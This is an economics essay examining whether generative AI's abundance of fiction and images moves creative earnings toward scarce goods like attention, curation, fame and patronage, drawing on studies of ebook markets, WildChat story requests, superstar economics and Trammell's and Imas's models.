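The literary scholar Mark McGurl described something like this in a 2021 book about Amazon. *AI Fiction in the Wild* quotes him on stories becoming less profitable because they are "increasingly interchangeable and widely available". Chakrabarty and colleagues make much the same case statistically in their study of dilution, and Judge Chhabria makes it in legal terms in his warning about a flooded market.

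The argument for relocation is:

1. When one thing becomes plentiful, value moves to whatever stays scarce.
2. Attention, trust, taste and well-known authors stay scarce.
3. Human creators own these things or can supply them.
4. So creative labour keeps its value in another form.

Kevin Kelly, co-founder of the magazine Wired, made this argument in 2008, when the worry was free copying on the internet. "Stuff which can't be copied becomes scarce and valuable", he wrote in the original *Better Than Free*, published by Edge. Kelly (2026), *Better Than Free*, an update for the age of AI on the author Tim Ferriss's blog, repeats the phrase. The Chicago economist Alex Imas similarly writes in *What will be scarce?* that "the economics of scarcity won't disappear, it'll just relocate."

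Both conclusions can be true, because one is about what a work earns and the other is about what a person earns. A novelist might lose $5,000 a year in ebook sales and gain $6,000 from paying subscribers. But the $6,000 might instead go to a different, more famous novelist.

### How much each human work might lose

Human works earn less if AI takes a share of spending faster than total spending grows:

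revenue per human work = total spending × human share / number of human works

AI books got about 12 percent of the use of ebooks released in 2025. If they got the same share of spending, and people wrote as many books as they would have without AI, readers would have to spend about 14 percent more on new ebooks for human authors to be no worse off (1 / 0.88 = 1.14).

Human creators may not benefit even when the market grows. On the stock-image site that Goldberg and Lam studied, sales of human-made images fell even though total sales rose.

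Books also take much longer to consume than pictures, which limits how many more books people can read. The two economists who host Justified Posteriors disagree about whether AI will have raised the total value people get from reading books by 2030. Andrey Fradkin puts the chance at 25 percent, and Seth Benzell at 75 percent. Fradkin thinks people are reading fewer books anyway, and that ChatGPT can replace manuals and textbooks. Benzell uses a chatbot to keep track of the characters in a Dostoevsky novel, and expects AI to make books more rewarding.

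These are guesses, but Fradkin's point about manuals reveals a gap in the data. Someone who asks a chatbot how to fix a tap may not buy a plumbing book, and counts of AI-generated books don't include that lost sale.

An author can respond by writing more, as established authors on Amazon seem to have done, but this works better for one author than for all of them. If every author publishes 20 percent more books and readers don't read more, each book gets a sixth fewer readers, and authors do more work for the same total income.

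### Free copies and new competitors

Kelly lists eight things people will pay for even when the work itself is free: getting it early, having it tailored to them, help understanding it, proof that it is genuine, convenience, a physical form such as a hardback or a concert, a way to support its creator, and help finding it.

He wrote the list for a world of free copies and says he "did not have to change much" for the new version. But AI mostly makes new works, not copies. Someone who likes a free recording of a Grateful Dead concert may buy a ticket to see the band, but someone who likes a chatbot's romance novel has no more reason than before to look up the human novelists it competes with. Even if touring made up for what musicians lost to free downloads, novelists may not have a similar way to replace lost income.

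Creators also can't sell all eight of the qualities Kelly lists. He concedes that the technology for finding work favours "the big aggregators", such as Netflix, over creators, and his examples of convenience are Spotify and Amazon Prime. Chatbots are very good at speed and tailoring. *AI Fiction in the Wild* describes a fan-fiction writer who released a chapter every two weeks while in graduate school. She discovered that a devoted reader had been putting each chapter into ChatGPT to get a version of the next one while waiting for hers.

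The remaining reasons to pay a creator are explanation, authenticity, physical form and patronage, and chatbots already compete on explanation. The other three look safer, but they suit some creators much better than others. For example, a children's author can visit schools and sell signed hardbacks, but someone who writes product descriptions has no fans to sell to.

### Who gains when attention is scarce

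The economist Herbert Simon wrote in 1971 that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", in an essay that the blog Conversable Economist (2015) quotes. He illustrated this with rabbits. The more rabbits there are, the scarcer lettuce becomes, and someone has to decide which rabbits get it. Information uses up attention in the same way, and most of the burden falls on the people who receive it.

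Attention belongs to readers, and novelists compete for it, so it is odd to list it among creators' assets. When attention becomes scarcer, novelists have to pay more for it, for instance in Amazon's auctions for sponsored placements, and Amazon keeps the money.

People who save readers' attention have a better claim to gain. Suppose a reader values their time at $10 an hour and needs an hour to realise that a novel isn't worth finishing. If p is the share of new novels worth finishing, the average number of bad ones before the first good one is

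(1 − p) / p

If one novel in five is good, a reader goes through four bad ones on average before finding it, and loses $40 of time. A critic whose recommendations are right half the time reduces this to one bad novel and $10 of time. The advice therefore saves the reader $30 of time for each good book, which is several times what most ebooks cost.

The critic would struggle to collect much of that $30, because a recommendation is even easier to copy than a novel. Once the critic has named the book, anyone can repeat the title. One good critic can also serve a million readers, so selection could become very valuable and still employ few people.

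By Simon's test, an information service saves attention if it "listens and thinks more than it speaks". A reviewer easily passes this test by reading fifty novels and recommending two. A novelist who starts a daily newsletter to stand out from AI books probably fails it, since every other novelist can do the same.

### Whether people are better at choosing

Many people in publishing expect selection to matter more than production. Madeline McIntosh, a former head of Penguin Random House, said in 2025 that the challenge for publishers was "solving the discovery problem", according to *AI Fiction in the Wild*.

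AI art provides some support for the idea that creative labour moves to selection. Youngblood and colleagues argue that most of what others attribute to the machine comes from people's choices. Christie's sold the *Portrait of Edmond Belamy* in 2018 as the work of an AI, but people had assembled the training pictures and decided which result to print. Teams in the AI Song Contest generated large amounts of music and then picked the parts they wanted.

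But AI may later be able to make choices that people make now. Youngblood and colleagues describe coding experiments in which either people or AI wrote the instructions and selected among the results. Replacing a human selector with AI did not reduce performance as long as a person still wrote the instructions, even though the AI gave inflated scores and preferred its own work. If the same holds for fiction, people's advantage lies in coming up with ideas, and a shift to selection would move them to the part of the job that is easier to automate. It may not hold, though, because code is easier to check than a novel.

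The computer-game experiment points the same way, since players preferred the games that AI designed alone to those that people had directed.

Users don't reliably reward the best work. On Artbreeder, a site where people remix each other's AI images, Youngblood and colleagues report that users preferred to build on simpler and less original pictures, even though the more original ones led to more popular remixes. A platform that ranks work by clicks can likewise end up promoting simpler, less original work.

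### Stars and beginners

Even if abundance moves creative labour to selection and quality, the shift could benefit very few people. In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), Sherwin Rosen explained why some performers earn so much more than others who are nearly as good. A theatre holds a limited number of people, so lesser singers find audiences too. Once recordings are cheap, everyone can listen to the best singer, who then earns far more than singers who are only slightly less talented.

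Adler (2005), in *Stardom and Talent*, doubts that stars are more talented than other artists. People enjoy art more when they know more about it, and they learn about it partly by talking to others who know the same artist. They therefore prefer artists who are already popular, so early luck can make an artist a star.

Adler also retells an example by Lex Borghans and Loek Groot that helps explain what AI could do to prices. Two buyers each value one artist's work at $2 and another's at $1. If nobody can copy the works, each artist sells one, at those prices. Once copying is free, the better artist could sell to both buyers, but the other artist can cut their own price almost to zero. The better artist can then charge each buyer no more than $1, and still earns $2 by selling to both.

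An AI book can limit a human author's price in the same way:

highest price = price of AI book + (value of human book − value of AI book)

Suppose a reader would get $8 worth of enjoyment from a human-written thriller and $5 worth from an AI thriller that costs $3. The AI thriller leaves the reader $2 better off, so the human author can charge up to $6. If better models make the AI thriller worth $7 at the same price, that limit falls to $4, even though the human-written book is just as good. The narrowing gap between AI and human-written books can therefore reduce what authors can charge even while their books are still better.

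Fame can protect some authors. If a reader gets another $2 of value from being able to discuss a well-known author's book with friends, that author can charge $6 again. Better AI prose doesn't reduce this extra $2, but unknown authors don't benefit from it.

Cheap AI content may also hurt beginners by making unknown writers riskier to try. *Superstars and mediocrities* (Terviö, 2009) argues that industries can end up with too many people of known but mediocre talent, who crowd out newcomers with more potential. The problem is worst when talent is hard to judge in advance and trying someone out is expensive. Self-publishing removed most of the cost of putting out a first novel, which should have helped. But trying an unknown novelist still takes a reader hours, and a flood of weak AI books makes those hours more likely to be wasted.

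Authors learn their trade and build a readership on books that sell modestly. If a beginner's first three novels each earn $1,000 instead of $3,000, the $6,000 loss is trivial to the market, but it might lead the author not to write a fourth.

There is some evidence that known names are doing better than beginners. Human-written novels are strongest among the best-selling 5 percent at launch, and Amazon's bonus for its most popular subscription authors has grown faster than the fund that all subscription authors share. But Upwork freelancers with strong credentials and reviews lost part of their advantage, and the most prolific illustrators on Pixiv cut back most. Fame may help much more when buyers are fans than when clients just need a job done.

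### Readers who generate their own stories

Readers could also ask a chatbot for a story instead of buying one. *AI Fiction in the Wild* is the main study of how often they do. It covers 573,453 English-language conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats by people who agreed to share them in return for free access to ChatGPT's models. About 34 percent of the conversations involved fiction. Roughly half of those were fan fiction, and more than a quarter were sexually explicit.

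The 34 percent figure reflects the activity of a few enthusiasts more than that of people in general. Of those who generated fiction, 2 percent produced over 80 percent of it. When the researchers counted only one conversation per user, the share of fiction fell to 7.1 percent.

*The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) finds a similar pattern in WildChat with a different method. It identifies 275,635 story prompts from 14,404 internet addresses, an average of about 19 each, but the median is two. Most people apparently ask for a story or two, while a small group asks for hundreds.

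Heavy users of AI fiction often ask for the same story again. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, the most prolific user started thousands of versions of a scene in which a video game character goes into labour. Among the top 2 percent of users with at least two fiction conversations, 69 percent of prompts repeated or nearly repeated an earlier one. The researchers call such users "infinite story demanders" and suspect that they enjoy the variations, but haven't interviewed any of them.

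A novelist can't supply a thousand versions of one scene, so much of this is probably new activity that doesn't reduce authors' sales. Fan fiction is also mostly free already. Erotica and romance are more exposed, because people buy them in large numbers and often want familiar plots. If a Kindle+ subscriber who reads twenty romances a month switches half that reading to a chatbot, romance authors lose about $19 a month at recent page rates. That money goes to other authors in the pool, as long as the subscriber doesn't cancel and Amazon doesn't cut the fund.

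The data run from April 2023 to May 2024, which is old for this subject. The chatbots' replies averaged 385 words then, so a reader would need over 500 of them to match the length of an average Harry Potter novel. Newer models write much longer stories, so readers now have a closer substitute for a book. The sample is also unusual, since the site required no account and may have attracted people who wanted to test the limits on explicit content.

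Some readers now use chatbots to write stories of their own. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) studies Reddit posts about Character.AI, a chatbot service with more than 20 million monthly users. One user says it helps with writer's block, while another calls it "my whole private world". Counts of AI books on Amazon don't include these stories, so they could miss much of the competition for readers' time.

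A private story also has a weakness as a substitute, because nobody else has read it. If Adler is right that people like art they can talk about, chatbot stories will not easily replace the novel that everyone is discussing. They could more easily replace yet another genre novel that its reader would not have discussed with anyone. That again favours stars over mid-ranking authors.

### Whether richer people buy more human work

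The most optimistic version of the relocation argument is about the long run. It starts with an observation by the economists William Baumol and William Bowen, which Chicago Booth's *Diagnosing William Baumol’s Cost Disease* explains. A Beethoven string quartet still takes four musicians as long to play as it did in his time, but musicians now earn much more. Ensembles have to pay more because musicians could otherwise take jobs in industries where productivity has risen. Live music therefore keeps getting more expensive compared with factory goods.

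Musicians' pay rises even when their productivity doesn't, because their employers must compete with other employers for workers. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, but Imas calls it "a feature, not a bug", because people keep spending money on human work that machines can't make cheaper. However, if AI lowers pay in other jobs too, musicians' employers will no longer have to raise wages to compete. The argument also applies less well to novels, because AI can produce one without a novelist, while a string quartet by definition needs four players.

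Imas relies more on how people's wants change as they get richer. He expects spending to shift to a "relational sector", where part of a product's value comes from a person's involvement. In 2022, the richest fifth of US households spent 4.3 times as much overall as the poorest fifth, and the ratio was much higher for categories such as restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

He also tested the effect of scarcity in an experiment with Graelin Mandel, in which people bid for art prints that were either the only copy or one of many. Being the only copy raised the value of human-made prints by 44 percent and of AI-generated ones by 21 percent. This should help people who sell original art or numbered prints. It helps ebook sellers less, because anyone can buy another copy of an ebook.

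Imas's argument is also less encouraging for creators than it seems, because most of the jobs he has in mind are in teaching, care, hospitality and similar services, which he says employ nearly 50 million people in the United States. Human labour could therefore keep its value in his sense while creative labour loses it, for example if illustrators retrain as nurses.

Philip Trammell shows how strong the case for human work could be before arguing against it, in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He imagines people who get satisfaction from machine-made goods, K, and from things only people can provide, L, such as concerts:

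u(K, L) = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Machine-made goods can provide ten times as much satisfaction as human ones. But as they become abundant, one more adds almost nothing, so their price collapses. If prices match what one more unit is worth, the share of spending on human work is

Le^(−L) / (Le^(−L) + 10Ke^(−K))

With L fixed at 1, it works out as follows:

| Machine-made goods per person (K) | Share of spending on human work |
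|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 2 | 12% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 99% |

Trammell doesn't think this will happen. One reason is that other things, such as land and natural resources, will stay scarce as well. Another is time. He changes the formula so that L is the fraction of people's time that they spend on human work:

u(K, L) = (1 − L)N(1 − e^(−K)) + L

In the model, N is the quality of what machines provide. An hour spent on human work is worth 1, and an hour spent on the machine alternative is worth N(1 − e^(−K)). Once the alternative is worth more than 1, people spend no time on human work, even if it is free. Real people differ more than the model assumes, but the same mechanism is familiar from entertainment. People spend far more in total on films than on live theatre, although a theatre ticket often costs more.

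The objection about time is the more serious one for creators, because their work takes time to enjoy. It also means that scarce attention could move value away from people, whereas in the relocation argument it is a reason for value to move to them.

Imas and Trammell read history differently. Trammell points out in a comment on Imas's essay that people are hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages but spend "a share of ~0 on human performers", presumably because inventors keep creating other things to buy. Imas argues that cheap factory goods replaced handmade ones when most households were poor, and that spending may return to handmade goods once factory goods are cheap enough. Trammell's example is closer to the situation of writers and musicians. Arts, entertainment and recreation account for 1.1 percent of US GDP, and pay in the sector accounts for less than 0.6 percent.

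Trammell adds that human work could keep a noticeable share of income only because of what a few top entertainers earn. Everyone else's pay would then fall as a share of the economy, as it would without relocation.

### What selection and direct sales pay

Translation is the clearest case so far of labour moving from making a work to checking its quality. The job has survived, consistent with the relocation argument, but correcting a machine's draft pays so much less per word that translators must work much faster to earn as much as before. Freelance editors and proofreaders didn't clearly gain either, since they belonged to the group whose earnings fell in the early Upwork study.

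Video work on Upwork, which includes turning AI clips into finished videos, has grown as a share of job posts. This looks like better evidence that creative labour is moving to selection and quality. But AI-related work pays barely more per hour than similar work, so an hour of selecting and arranging earns roughly what an hour of making did.

Ferriss adds examples of direct sales and memberships to Kelly's essay. The fantasy novelist Brandon Sanderson raised $41.75 million on Kickstarter for four novels, with illustrated and leather-bound editions. Ben Thompson charges $15 a month for Stratechery, a newsletter that interprets technology news people can read elsewhere for free. Maria Popova has run The Marginalian, a free site about literature, science and art, on readers' donations since 2006. Of the people Ferriss lists, she is the closest to a professional curator, but he doesn't say what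 she earns.

These cases show that readers will pay for more than text, but not that AI has made readers willing to pay more. All three people built their audiences before ChatGPT came out, and Sanderson's campaign ended eight months before its release. Ferriss also picked successes. A fair test would follow a group of small presses, editors or newsletter writers from 2022 onwards, including those who gave up.

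Earning money directly from readers appears hard on a small scale. At Thompson's price, 1,000 subscribers bring in $180,000 a year before fees. A novelist with 2,000 readers, of whom 2 percent pay $5 a month, would get $2,400 a year. One reader who replied to Kelly's essay wrote that patronage seemed possible for creators with huge followings, but that for those with fewer followers it "feels like a mountain not to be climbed".
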